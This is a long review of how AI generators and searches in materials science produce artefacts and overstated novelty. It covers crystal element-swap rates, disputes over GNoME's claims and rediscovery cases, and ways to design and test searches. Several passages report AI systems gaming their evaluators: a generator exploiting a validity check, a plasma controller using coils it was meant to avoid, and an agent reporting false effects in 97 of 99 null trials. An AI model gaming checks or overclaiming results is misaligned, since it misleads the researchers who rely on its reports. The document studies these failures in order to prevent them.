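In *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, Negishi and Walsh (2026) measured how often generators only swap elements in known crystals. They took 10,000 crystals from each of five generators and kept the metastable ones with chemically plausible formulas. If a crystal matched nothing in the training data, they selected up to six similar training crystals, replaced their elements with the new crystal's, relaxed the results and ran the matcher again to see whether any matched the new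 one. The table shows three of the generators and crystals from the Materials Project that the developers had kept out of the training data.

| Source | Copy of a training crystal | Element swap | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Held-out Materials Project crystals | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

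Across the five generators, 81–92% of the crystals were copies or swaps. A standard novelty check removes only the copies, and about three quarters of the MatterGen crystals that pass it are swaps. Crystalite had the highest mSUN on the LeMat-GenBench leaderboard in June 2026, yet nine in ten of its crystals were copies or swaps.

But the held-out crystals, which did not come from a generator, had an even higher share of copies and swaps. Chemists have long found new compounds by substituting elements in known structures, and the results can be very different materials. Silicon, for example, has the same structure as diamond. A generator's output can therefore be valuable even when its swap rate is high, but a high rate does suggest that a simpler method could have produced most of it.

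The "neither" column may also overstate originality. One MatterGen crystal in that column was a known structure with a nickel atom removed, and another was two known structures stacked together. Among cubic crystals, the most symmetrical kind, MatterGen produced only copies and swaps, even though the training data covered less than 5% of the possible cubic arrangements that Negishi and Walsh counted.

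Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, tested a simpler method, ion exchange, which replaces elements in stable known crystals with others that often take their place in experimentally reported structures. For each method, they used DFT to check 500 crystals absent from the Materials Project. Of the ion-exchange crystals, 9.2% were on or below the hull, compared with 3.0% for MatterGen and 1.4% for placing random elements in known structures. Ion exchange also produced more crystals that were already known, but after allowing for that, it yielded 6.7 new stable crystals per 100 attempts, compared with 2.8 for MatterGen.

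Generators had advantages too. When Szymanski and Bartel filtered the candidates with a machine-learned potential before using DFT, FTCP, an older generator, had a stability rate of 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange. FTCP was also better at producing crystals with a requested band gap.

Only generators produced structures that fitted no known pattern. About 91 of the 2,000 crystals from the four generators were of this kind, and none was on the hull. This is weak evidence against generators, because only about two would have been on the hull even if the unusual structures had been as stable as the rest of each generator's output.

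The percentage of crystals that count as novel can depend heavily on the database they are checked against. Szymanski and Bartel found that 72.4% of their ion-exchange crystals were novel, meaning absent from the Materials Project. Betala and colleagues tested a similar set against their much larger database, and only 1.4% were novel. They also found that novelty for MatterGen fell from 83.1% to 70.5% when they switched from a small reference set to the large one.

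### The 2.2 million crystals from GNoME

The best-known claim of novelty in this field comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million structures below the existing hull and called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". About 385,000 of them lay on the final hull, which included the new structures.

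In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries on this list at random and traced each to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, from a smaller GNoME collection they also checked, is almost identical to a known compound that has phosphorus in place of arsenic. Many other entries put nearly identical elements, such as neighbouring rare earths, on separate sites, although these would almost certainly mix at random in a real sample. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities.

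Ten entries are a small sample. If only three quarters of the list had known structures, all ten would still have them about one time in 18. But the whole list shows signs of the same problem. Its four most common symmetry groups all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the entries. Among experimentally reported crystals, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks one, and it covers about 1%. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) describes a test that checks whether similar atoms are spread over too many kinds of site. In a sample of 5,000 GNoME structures, every structure in the least symmetrical group failed the test.

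In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind stood by all the claims in its paper. It said scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had partly intended to put different elements into known structures. The independent syntheses are good evidence that many predictions are realistic, but they don't show that the list as a whole is new or useful. Cheetham and Seshadri had already accepted that the method gives credible overall compositions. They also expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not found any.

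Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as "new". Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, combined 55 databases into a list of 14.6 million distinct crystals and compared GNoME's structures with it. If a structure counts as known only when the list contains a matching structure, 96.7% of GNoME's structures are new. The share falls to 91.0% if a recorded formula is enough to make a structure known, and to 45.0% if a structure also counts as known when some recorded crystal has the same ratio of elements and the same symmetry group.

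Song and colleagues used that last rule for their main result, that 55–100% of the structures in the nine sets they tested were not new. But two crystals can share a ratio and a symmetry group and still have different structures, so the rule overstates how much is known. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examines the novelty of element combinations and ratios separately in a sample of 5,000 public GNoME entries. Only 3.6% had a combination of elements found in any experimental formula recorded since 1980, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio, so GNoME's novelty seems to lie mostly in its combinations of elements.

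### Results that somebody already had

A database check also misses unpublished work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI had taken the first steps of a biological discovery on its own. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, the company's scientists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search databases of billions of gene sequences for more. The agents found candidates in jumbo phages, a type of virus that infects bacteria. The gene for each enzyme lay near an array of genes for RNA molecules, so Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

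Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same systems for four years. He found them in 2022, and a company he had advised included the enzymes in a 2023 patent filing. His group had not published its findings, but it had shared a draft manuscript and other unpublished results with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while using it for everyday work. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, but said he could not be sure and that coincidences happen.

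Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Both accounts of novelty could be true, because specialists can know about a system that is absent from the published literature. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. The patent filing might count as an earlier report, depending on when it became public and whether it described the RNA arrays, which Anthropic considers central to Claude's contribution.

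Whether Claude found the systems independently is a separate question. Two groups searching the same public data could easily find the same enzymes, but Mestre argues that these are rare and that their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence. Complete records of the agents' work would show whether they reached the arrays through a systematic search. Ruling out a hint from the training data would also require auditing that data.

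A mathematics problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty with Google DeepMind's Aletheia. Of the 13 Erdős problems it answered as intended, eight already had solutions in the literature. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. Checking for this is hard because an older paper may use different terms or prove a more general theorem that includes the answer.

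### When a rediscovery is useful

A rediscovery can be a good test of a method if the method had no access to the answer. Song and colleagues used trained models to search their combined database for crystals that strongly resist compression. One result was ReN₂, a compound of rhenium and nitrogen. None of the 55 databases listed its bulk modulus, but an earlier experiment had measured it at 428 GPa. The model predicted 349 GPa, which was 18% too low but well above the search's threshold of 250 GPa. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy, but the team also used DFT to check 57 candidates that people had already made, and confirmed that 46 were mechanically stable and above the threshold.

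Rediscovery can also recover overlooked knowledge. GPT-5 found existing solutions to the ten Erdős problems rather than solving them itself, so a mathematician who needs one of the answers can now read the paper that contains it.

A study published in *Science* in October 2026 went further and used old records to guide new experiments. It concerned MXenes, materials a few atoms thick that might be useful for storing energy or filtering water. According to Infobae, a team led from Linköping University in Sweden used machine learning to search two large repositories for compounds with the layered structure typical of MXenes. The team found 56 close matches, 33 of which nobody had recognised as MXenes. Chemists had made several of these decades before the term came into use.

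The 33 compounds were not new, but the team was the first to recognise what they were. The team then used the records to choose what to make next and produced 18 compounds, some already known and others not previously explored. Eleven of these were MXenes containing rare-earth elements. Measurements on the holmium compounds showed a form of magnetic order, but many of the other predicted properties still need testing.

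## How can a search be built to produce fewer artefacts?

Checking results one at a time is slow, so it helps to design a search that produces fewer false ones. Researchers can do this by changing the score or by limiting what the search may propose. Either change will also make the search miss some real discoveries.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

If the evaluator estimates its own uncertainty, a simple way to counter a search's drift towards unfamiliar candidates is to use

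score = prediction − k × uncertainty

where a larger k makes the search more cautious. Suppose a surrogate model places crystal P 0.10 eV per atom below the hull with an uncertainty of 0.08, and crystal Q 0.04 below with an uncertainty of 0.01. P has the better prediction. With k = 1, however, P scores 0.02 and Q scores 0.03, so the search picks Q. If P really was the better crystal, the search has missed it.

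Searches often estimate uncertainty from the spread of predictions in an ensemble, a set of models trained in the same way from different random starting numbers. This fails when the models make similar wrong predictions. If five models place a crystal between 0.29 and 0.31 eV per atom below the hull, the uncertainty penalty is tiny, even if the crystal is unstable. The penalty also does little against heavy-tailed errors unless the spread is large for the few candidates with huge errors.

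*Adaptive fine-tuning of foundation models for crystal structure prediction* (2026) describes a search for compounds of calcium, iron and nickel that compared two models with different designs and used DFT to recalculate the structures on which they disagreed. This can reveal errors specific to one design, but both models learned from the same DFT data, so a gap in those data could mislead both. Different potentials can fail on the same compound, as twelve did on silver perchlorate.

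In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026) tested two ways of using uncertainty in a search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein targeted by some cancer drugs. A model trained on 800 molecules guided the search, and a model trained on about 36,000 served as the reference. Without correction, the guiding model overestimated activity by about 0.9 log units, or roughly a factor of eight, and the error grew as the search continued.

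Adding uncertainty to the score hardly changed the number of false hits in this test. Giving uncertain molecules less influence on the generator's training raised the share of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled their number, although the hits were checked with the larger model and not in a laboratory. Using both methods together can make the search too cautious, and in several simulated tests the combination found far fewer hits.

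### Staying near known examples

A search can also avoid unreliable predictions by staying close to the evaluator's training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each proposed wing is from its 20 nearest training designs and rejects any wing beyond a fixed limit.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, instead combined the evaluator's prediction with a generator trained on known examples. Their method aims to produce each candidate x with a probability proportional to

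P(S given x) × p(x)

Here P(S given x) is the predicted chance that x has the desired property S, and p(x) is the chance that the original generator would produce x. Suppose the predictor gives one protein a 90% chance of being bright enough and another 45%, but the generator is 1,000 times more likely to produce the second. The method then favours the second by a factor of 500.

Because very good candidates are rare, the method starts with an easy target and raises it each round, retraining a copy of the generator on the most promising samples. It weights these samples so that p(x) always refers to the original generator. This prevents the search from gradually drifting away from that generator, as it could if each round's best samples became the new baseline.

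Brookes and colleagues tested the new method on fluorescent proteins, using a simulation fitted to real measurements as the ground truth. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. Methods that ignored how similar a sequence was to known ones found proteins with high predicted brightness but low true brightness, while the new method reached the highest true brightness. Brookes and colleagues also warn that p(x) can mislead a search, because an excellent protein unlike any known one would have little chance of appearing.

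Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, made the evaluator itself more pessimistic. They trained it to minimise

½ × (squared error on known designs) + α × (average prediction for designs found by search − average prediction for known designs)

The training program obtains the "designs found by search" by starting from known designs and changing them for 50 steps to raise the model's own prediction. Training then lowers the predictions for these designs, which are the most likely to mislead a search. The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks. But if α is too large, the model predicts such low scores for unfamiliar designs that the search never leaves the known ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists many later methods for searching with a fixed dataset,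 including other conservative models as well as generators that learn to produce promising designs directly.

Crystal generators trained by reinforcement learning often use a divergence penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original generator. Hovmand, Elsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR*, show how much this restricts a search. With the penalty, the best possible generator can increase the probability of any chemical composition by at most a factor of

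e^(ΔR/β)

where ΔR is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If ΔR is 1 and β is 0.5, the limit is about 7.4. A composition that the original generator proposes once in a million crystals could then appear at most about seven times in a million, however good it is.

The same limit does little to stop an exploit that uses common elements. The rise in fluorine compounds that Prakash and colleagues saw despite such a penalty was only fivefold.

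Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily lead to new chemistry either. When Hovmand and colleagues trained the generator Crystalite without one, the share of distinct formulas in its output fell from 99% to between 40% and 50%. The number of generated crystals with formulas already in the training data rose from 166 to more than 600 per 1,000.

Splitting the generator in two gave better results. One program, trained on the reward, chose a chemical formula, and a separate structure predictor, which the reward could not change, arranged the atoms. In the paper's own evaluation, this raised mSUN from 11.4% to 47.6%. When the structure predictor was also trained on a reward for stability, the share of output that was unique, novel and on or below the hull fell from 22.1% to 10.7%.

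### Correcting the evaluator during the search

A search can also improve its evaluator by recalculating promising candidates with the slow method and retraining on the results. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, kept a general machine-learned potential and trained a second model to correct it:

corrected energy = potential's energy + Δ

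The second model learns Δ from the differences between DFT and the potential. If the potential places a structure 0.30 eV per atom below the hull and DFT places it 0.10 above, Δ is +0.40 for that structure and will be similar for others like it. The search then stops proposing structures from that group, and DFT is used to check the ones it proposes instead.

Retraining can require little data. *Charting the thermodynamic stability of hybrid perovskite alloys with machine learning* (2026) reports five rounds of retraining, after which each training set held 2,000 structures, about a tenth of what the team's previous model needed. The search for calcium–iron–nickel compounds took only three rounds.

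Researchers should recalculate the top-ranked candidates, since a random sample can easily miss the errors that matter. If a model badly overrates one candidate in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no overrated candidates. But a search that picks the best of 1,000 has a 63% chance of considering at least one, and may well choose it. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that checking the model's own top picks requires close to the least checking that can guarantee the quality of its choices.

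They also propose that only true evaluations should count as confirmation of a result. A model's predictions may suggest candidates and even serve as training data, but if they also counted as confirmation, the model's errors could pass as confirmed results. Ma and Zhao constructed a case in which a search that treats predictions as measurements always certifies the wrong candidate, without making any real measurements.

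Following the rule can still save a lot of work. In tests on neural network design, where every true answer was known, a checked model reduced the number of true evaluations per confirmed design by a factor of 25 when the work of training and checking was spread over many designs. For a campaign of only 100 designs, the factor was 14.

Recalculating the top candidates corrects those the model overrated but misses those it underrated. If a model predicts that a stable crystal lies 0.2 eV per atom above the hull, the search will probably discard it before anyone runs DFT. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, warn that data chosen by a search are not a representative sample and can bias the model. Using some of the available DFT calculations on randomly chosen candidates would help with both problems, but would leave fewer for checking the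 top candidates.

### Removing an option

The most reliable way to prevent an exploit is to build a search that cannot express it. Dharna and colleagues describe an exploit in a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to confine the hot plasma needed for fusion. Researchers trained a neural network to keep the plasma stable by controlling the magnetic coils. It succeeded, but used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Engineers knew to avoid this, but nobody had included the rule in the training. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared the machine would break.

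The team removed those coils from the network's options and retrained it, and the network could still control the plasma. A penalty might not have stopped it from using the coils, but removing them also ruled out any safe and useful uses.

Some generators also build chemical rules into their output. *AMGenC* (2026) generates amorphous materials, whose atoms have no repeating pattern, and makes the charges in every sample add up to zero. For silica, this guarantees exactly two oxygen atoms per silicon atom. *OxiGen* (2026) includes the charge of each atom when generating a crystal. This approach may exclude real materials with metallic or strongly covalent bonds, because their atoms often have no clear whole-number charge.

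A hard filter instead checks candidates after generation. *FamilySpace* (2026) uses typical rules, which require atoms to be at least 0.5 Å apart and charges to balance. The distance limit is very loose. Even the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule are 0.74 Å apart, and the false lead structures from the holes in one potential would pass it.

The charge rule exempts pure elements and all-metal compounds, which are real materials but don't consist of balanced ions. A search can exploit these exemptions. When Hovmand and colleagues trained their program against the validity check from LeMat-GenBench, about 80% of its formulas became all-metal. Its mSUN on that benchmark was 32.5%, higher than that of any ordinary generator they evaluated, but almost none of its crystals were on the hull.

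### How many real compounds a filter rejects

Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, developed a filter with adjustable strictness. It looks for an oxidation state for each element, roughly the charge on each atom if electrons moved completely from one element to another. The charges must satisfy

Σ xᵢqᵢ = 0

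where xᵢ is the number of atoms of element i in the formula and qᵢ is their charge. Elements that attract electrons more strongly must also have the more negative charges. Mg₂O fails because magnesium's only allowed charge is +2 and oxygen's is −2, which gives 2 × 2 − 2 = +2.

The threshold θ sets how common each oxidation state must be. At θ = 0.10, for example, a state must account for at least a tenth of the element's recorded occurrences in the ICSD. The table shows how many crystals fail as more rules are applied. The known crystals are Materials Project structures with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell.

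| Rule added | Known crystals rejected | MatterGen crystals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Charges balance | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Charges follow the attraction for electrons | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Each state has at least three records | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| θ = 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.3% |
| θ = 0.10 | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| θ = 0.50 | 40.3% | 52.3% |

Raising θ from 0.05 to 0.50 rejects another 18% of the known crystals but only another 13% of MatterGen's, so beyond a certain point the filter removes known crystals faster than generated ones. In a separate test on about 10,000 ICSD structures, setting θ to 0.05 removed 28.6% of them, and setting it to 0.50 removed 49.8%.

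The filter's strictest setting, θ = 0.50, excludes some real compounds because it allows only one oxidation state per element. Manganese, for example, has an oxidation state of +2 in MnO, +4 in MnO₂ and +7 in Mn₂O₇, so at most one of these compounds can pass.

A strict filter can still be useful if a laboratory has time for only a few candidates. Mastej and colleagues applied the filter to possible perovskites, compounds with the general formula ABX₃. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest reduced the number of allowed formulas from 11,091 to 781 and raised the share that were already known from 5.4% to 29.4%. But it also reduced the share of all known perovskites that passed from 90.7% to 34.9%. Not all rejected candidates were unstable, either. Among crystals from six generators, 35% of those that failed the strictest setting were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, compared with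 62% of those that passed.

The same rules can serve as a reward during training. A pass-or-fail reward had little effect on the generator Chemeleon2 because most of its crystals already passed. Its mSUN fell from 7.6% to 7.0%. A graded reward that favoured common oxidation states raised mSUN to 9.1% and the metastable share from 33% to 43%, but novelty fell from 71% to 63%. The graded reward gives the maximum score to pure elements and all-metal crystals, so some of the gain in metastability may have come from ordinary alloys.

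Pass-or-fail rewards give a generator little to learn from when almost nothing passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) describes this problem in searches where nearly every molecule scored zero. Its solution is to reward the estimated probability that a molecule meets each requirement.

### Asking for good enough

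Many projects need a material that meets certain requirements, not the best one possible. *Good enough is better* (Maguire, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with these two goals among more than 40,000 possible alloys of six metals. Only 22 met all five requirements, which included a density below 9 grams per cubic centimetre and a yield strength (the stress at which the alloy starts to deform permanently) above 700 megapascals.

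One search looked for the best trade-offs between four properties, meaning alloys that no other alloy beats on one property without being worse on another. This is a poor guide to usefulness, because 12,591 alloys were best trade-offs and only 18 of those met the requirements. The other search always tested the alloy with the highest estimated chance of meeting every requirement:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

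In 200 simulated runs, the second search found its first usable alloy after an average of 9 steps, or 5 if the researchers gave it rough initial physical estimates. By step 48 it had found 21 of the 22 usable alloys. The search for the best trade-offs found usable alloys no faster than random selection. That search was not given most of the requirements, so the result shows the value of including them more than a weakness of optimisation.

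Searching for a candidate that is good enough, rather than the best, also makes the search less likely to pick one because of a large prediction error. Suppose one alloy has a predicted strength of 900 MPa with an uncertainty of 200, and another has 780 MPa with an uncertainty of 40. A search for the strongest alloy would pick the first. A search for the alloy most likely to exceed 700 MPa would pick the second, which has a 98% chance compared with 84% for the first if the errors are normally distributed. This is similar to subtracting the uncertainty from the prediction, and it also depends on estimating the uncertainty accurately.

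Maguire and colleagues did not test this effect on artefacts, and they treated calculated properties as the true values. Multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the requirements are independent, which can make the result too high or too low. The main drawback is that a search that only requires 700 MPa does not favour exceptional alloys. Maguire and colleagues suggest finding a usable alloy first and then optimising among those that meet the requirements.

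### Keeping the candidates varied

A search that rewards only high scores can produce the same few candidates repeatedly. When Hovmand and colleagues turned off every mechanism for variety in their crystal search, 96.3% of its structures were metastable, but only 0.7% had distinct formulas, and mSUN was 0.4%. Nearly all the formulas were already in the reference database.

Their most effective remedy was a novelty score that compared each crystal with known structures and with everything the search had already made, so repeating a crystal soon stopped earning a reward. With this mechanism alone, every formula was distinct and mSUN reached 52.0%. Medina and Janet used a similar rule for molecules, applying a penalty once too many shared the same core structure. Such rules broaden the search, but they can stop the search from exploring close variants of a promising drug, where a small change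 might matter.

Variety limits how much of the output a single exploit can take over, but it does not make the evaluator more accurate. The full version of Hovmand and colleagues' search produced 99.9% distinct formulas. In one comparison, 13.6% of its output was unique, novel and on or below the hull by their own evaluation. That fell to 0.4% when they used different potentials, another relaxation method and a different hull. Under the same change, Crystalite, which its developers had selected using another potential, rose from 1.7% to 9.8%. Much of the search's apparent success depended on the evaluator used to train it, though without DFT checks it is unclear which evaluation is more accurate.

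## Which tests separate a discovery from an artefact?

Even a well-designed search returns some artefacts, so researchers have to test its results. The tests range from a program that checks bond lengths in a fraction of a second to another laboratory repeating an experiment months later.

### How much each test adds

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate is real after it passes a test. It is simplest to use odds, the ratio of real candidates to false ones:

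odds after passing = odds before × (share of real candidates that pass / share of false candidates that pass)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is real, and a test passes 90% of the real candidates and 5% of the false ones. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The table shows what happens to a million candidates over three such tests with independent errors.

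| Tests passed | Real candidates left | False candidates left | Chance that a candidate is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Two | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
| Three | 729 | 125 | 85% |

Three tests make it likely that a candidate is real, but they also discard 271 of the 1,000 real candidates.

These figures depend heavily on the tests making independent errors. If a second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, every candidate that passed once passes again, and the chance stays at 1.8%. Often the errors overlap only in part. Suppose the second test passes 5% of all false candidates, but half of those that the first test wrongly passed. Passing it then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the chance rises to about 3% instead of 24%. A second test's ability to reject the false candidates that passed the first therefore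 matters more than its average accuracy.

With independent errors, the order of the tests does not affect the final chance, but it does affect the cost. If a cheap test comes first, the expensive one has to handle about 51,000 candidates instead of a million. The usual order, from roughly the cheapest to the most expensive, is:

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks | Impossible structures and failed calculations | Wrong answers that look normal |
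| An evaluator the search never used | Errors specific to the search's own evaluator | Errors that both evaluators share |
| Control searches | Gains that a simpler method would also produce | Evaluator errors that affect every search |
| Held-out data | Overfitting | Failures under conditions the data do not cover |
| Expert inspection | Trivial results and misstated questions | Faults that nobody can see by looking |
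| Synthesis or measurement | Compounds that nobody can make, and wrong predictions | Misidentified samples and earlier discoveries |
| Replication by another group | Errors specific to one laboratory | Errors in a method that both groups use |

### Checking the calculations

Sanity checks are useful even when a program reports success. One of the DFT relaxations that Prakash and colleagues ran on their generated crystals was logged as successful, but the final energy of the six atoms was about +17,000 eV.

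Counting the failures is useful too. The share of crystals from their generator that passed the benchmark's structural checks fell from 94.1% before training to 69.8% after, so the search that tripled mSUN also raised the share of invalid structures about fivefold.

DFT was the independent evaluator. The team wrote down how it would choose the crystals before running any calculations. It then drew 90, excluded two whose calculations failed, and divided the remaining 88 into those with at least 12 known competing phases and those on sparse hulls. The 63 agreements out of 67 mentioned earlier came from the well-documented hulls, where DFT and the machine-learned potential differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average.

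This is good evidence that most of the gain did not come from errors in the potential. The evidence is weaker for the final generator, which produced only 22 of the 67 crystals. DFT agreed with the potential on 20 of those, but with so few crystals the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 97%. One of the 20 agreements, on Co₁₀Ho, does not confirm a metastable crystal. The potential placed it 0.101 eV per atom above the hull and DFT placed it 0.283 above, so they agree only that it exceeds the 0.1 limit.

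The average difference between DFT and the potential was 0.026 eV per atom for crystals from the final generator and 0.009 for those from an earlier version. The search may have moved towards crystals for which the potential is less accurate, or the two samples may differ in chemistry.

A disagreement does not show which side is wrong. Mg₂Yb₄ had the largest of the four reversals, moving from 0.012 eV per atom below the hull to 0.155 above it. The databases behind the DFT hull treat ytterbium's electrons differently, so the error may be in the reference energies rather than the potential.

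### Why DFT could not settle the sparse hulls

The other 21 crystals lay on sparse hulls. DFT and the potential agreed on 19 of them, but this agreement supports only the energies, because the hull used for the DFT comparison lacks the same phases. If the compound AB were missing from that hull, a hypothetical crystal A₃B could wrongly fall below it even if DFT confirmed the crystal's energy exactly.

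Missing reference phases can only make a crystal look too stable, so they cast doubt only on favourable results. DFT placed two of the 21 crystals, Ge₁₄Yb₆ and a packing of pure rubidium, more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. If those energies are right, both will stay at least that far above it however many reference phases are added. The stability of the other 19 remains uncertain until someone calculates the missing phases, which Prakash and colleagues recommend doing for promising candidates.

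### Control searches

A control search repeats the original search with one part removed or replaced, to find out which part produced the gain. Such controls can require little computing time, since each training run by Prakash and colleagues took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

One control was the selection experiment described at the start, which kept the 2,500 most stable of 47,795 crystals from the untrained generator. Training generated almost the same number of crystals, 48,000, but mSUN was only 7.7% with selection alone, compared with 45.5% after training. Keeping only the top 1,000 lowered it to 4.4%.

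That control is less decisive than it looks, because it selected only for stability while the training reward also covered novelty. At a rate of 13.4%, the untrained generator's 47,795 crystals should have included about 6,400 that were metastable, unique and novel (mSUN). Selecting for novelty as well would probably have found many of them. The main benefit of training is therefore that it reduces the number of crystals generated per mSUN crystal from about 7.5 to 2.2. This reduction offsets the 48,000 crystals generated in training after about 9,000 mSUN crystals, ignoring any useful ones made during training.

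Another control tested whether the gain came from choosing better elements or arranging them better. The elements came from the original generator, so training could change only the positions of the atoms and the shape of the cell. mSUN fell to 9.8%, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the choice of elements. This run also lacked the rewards for novelty and variety. Losing the reward for novelty and uniqueness cannot explain the drop, because a run that chose its own elements without that reward still reached 39.3%.

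The 39.3% result also addresses a circularity, which is that the reward included novelty and uniqueness and the benchmark counts both. About 80% of the gain remained without those terms in the reward. The reward and the benchmark still overlap on stability, because the potential used in training is one of three that the benchmark combines to judge it.

Finally, the team exchanged rewards with the generator Chemeleon2. The table gives mSUN for each combination.

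| | In Prakash and colleagues' generator | In Chemeleon2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues' reward | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Chemeleon2's reward | 18.6% | 36.6% |

Their reward did better in both generators, which suggests that it does not merely suit one program, but each result comes from a single training run. The advantage in Chemeleon2 also depends on scoring crystals without relaxing them first, as that program normally does. When the team added relaxation, their reward reached only 23.5%, well below the 36.6% from Chemeleon2's own reward. They had kept each program's usual procedure so that a swap would change only the reward, which is reasonable.

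### Searching where there is nothing to find

A null control runs the whole search on data with no real signal. Anything the search finds there is false, so the number of findings shows how many false ones to expect from the real search. If a program reports 40 correlations in real data and an average of 30 in scrambled copies, about three quarters of the 40 are probably false. Unlike a correction for multiple testing, this estimate does not require a list of every test the program might have run.

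The trials of a useless employment programme described earlier were null controls, and one AI agent reported a significant effect in 97 of 99. If an agent reports an effect 98% of the time when none exists, its report can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the report is almost no evidence of an effect, however careful the analysis looks.

Physicists used a null control on a much larger scale for the first detection of gravitational waves, in 2015. The two LIGO detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a gravitational wave reaches both within 10 milliseconds. The team shifted one detector's record in time by more than that and searched for matching signals again, so any match had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of background. The search covered three types of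 signal, and no coincidence of the same type as the real signal was as strong. To account for searching three types, the team divided the 608,000 years by three and reported a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years.

The scrambling must remove the signal and leave everything else intact. Shuffling every column of a table separately also destroys the relationships among the inputs, which can change how easily a program finds false patterns. Shuffling only the outcome column avoids this. In a time series, neighbouring measurements often resemble each other, and a full shuffle removes that resemblance. This is one reason to shift the whole record instead, as the LIGO team did.

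In a crystal search, researchers could shuffle the stability scores within each round, train as usual and measure mSUN. Any rise could not come from learning about stability. Prakash and colleagues did not report such a run. The test would not detect a missing competing phase or a systematic error in the potential, because both affect the final evaluation.

### Data and people outside the loop

Held-out data detect overfitting only while the search cannot learn from the results. He et al. propose strict separation, in which one signal guides the search and a protected test determines which candidates count as discoveries. The search may receive a candidate's pass or fail result from the test, but never its score. They predict that this would reduce false discoveries even if the candidates stayed the same, and propose an experiment to check this prediction.

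An analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents, looked at agents that submitted whichever solution had the best validation score. Choosing the solution with the best score on the hidden test instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this gap is probably luck, because the hidden test also decides the medals, so choosing its top scorer benefits from that test's random errors. The figure is better read as an upper limit on what the agents lost by relying on validation scores.

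Expert inspection catches problems that none of the automated tests can detect. Prakash and colleagues took the first 20 single-element crystals that their search had exploited and ran them through MatterGen's evaluation program, which classed 16 as stable, unique and novel. Using different software did not help, because both programs count a familiar metal in a new packing as novel. A chemist would recognise the problem from the formula alone, but nobody has time to inspect thousands of crystals.

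### Two superconductors, from prediction to measurement

Experiments can test all the assumptions behind a computed prediction at once. For example, laboratory experiments have tested a prediction of superconductivity, the ability to carry electric current without resistance below a certain temperature, in the compounds YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂.

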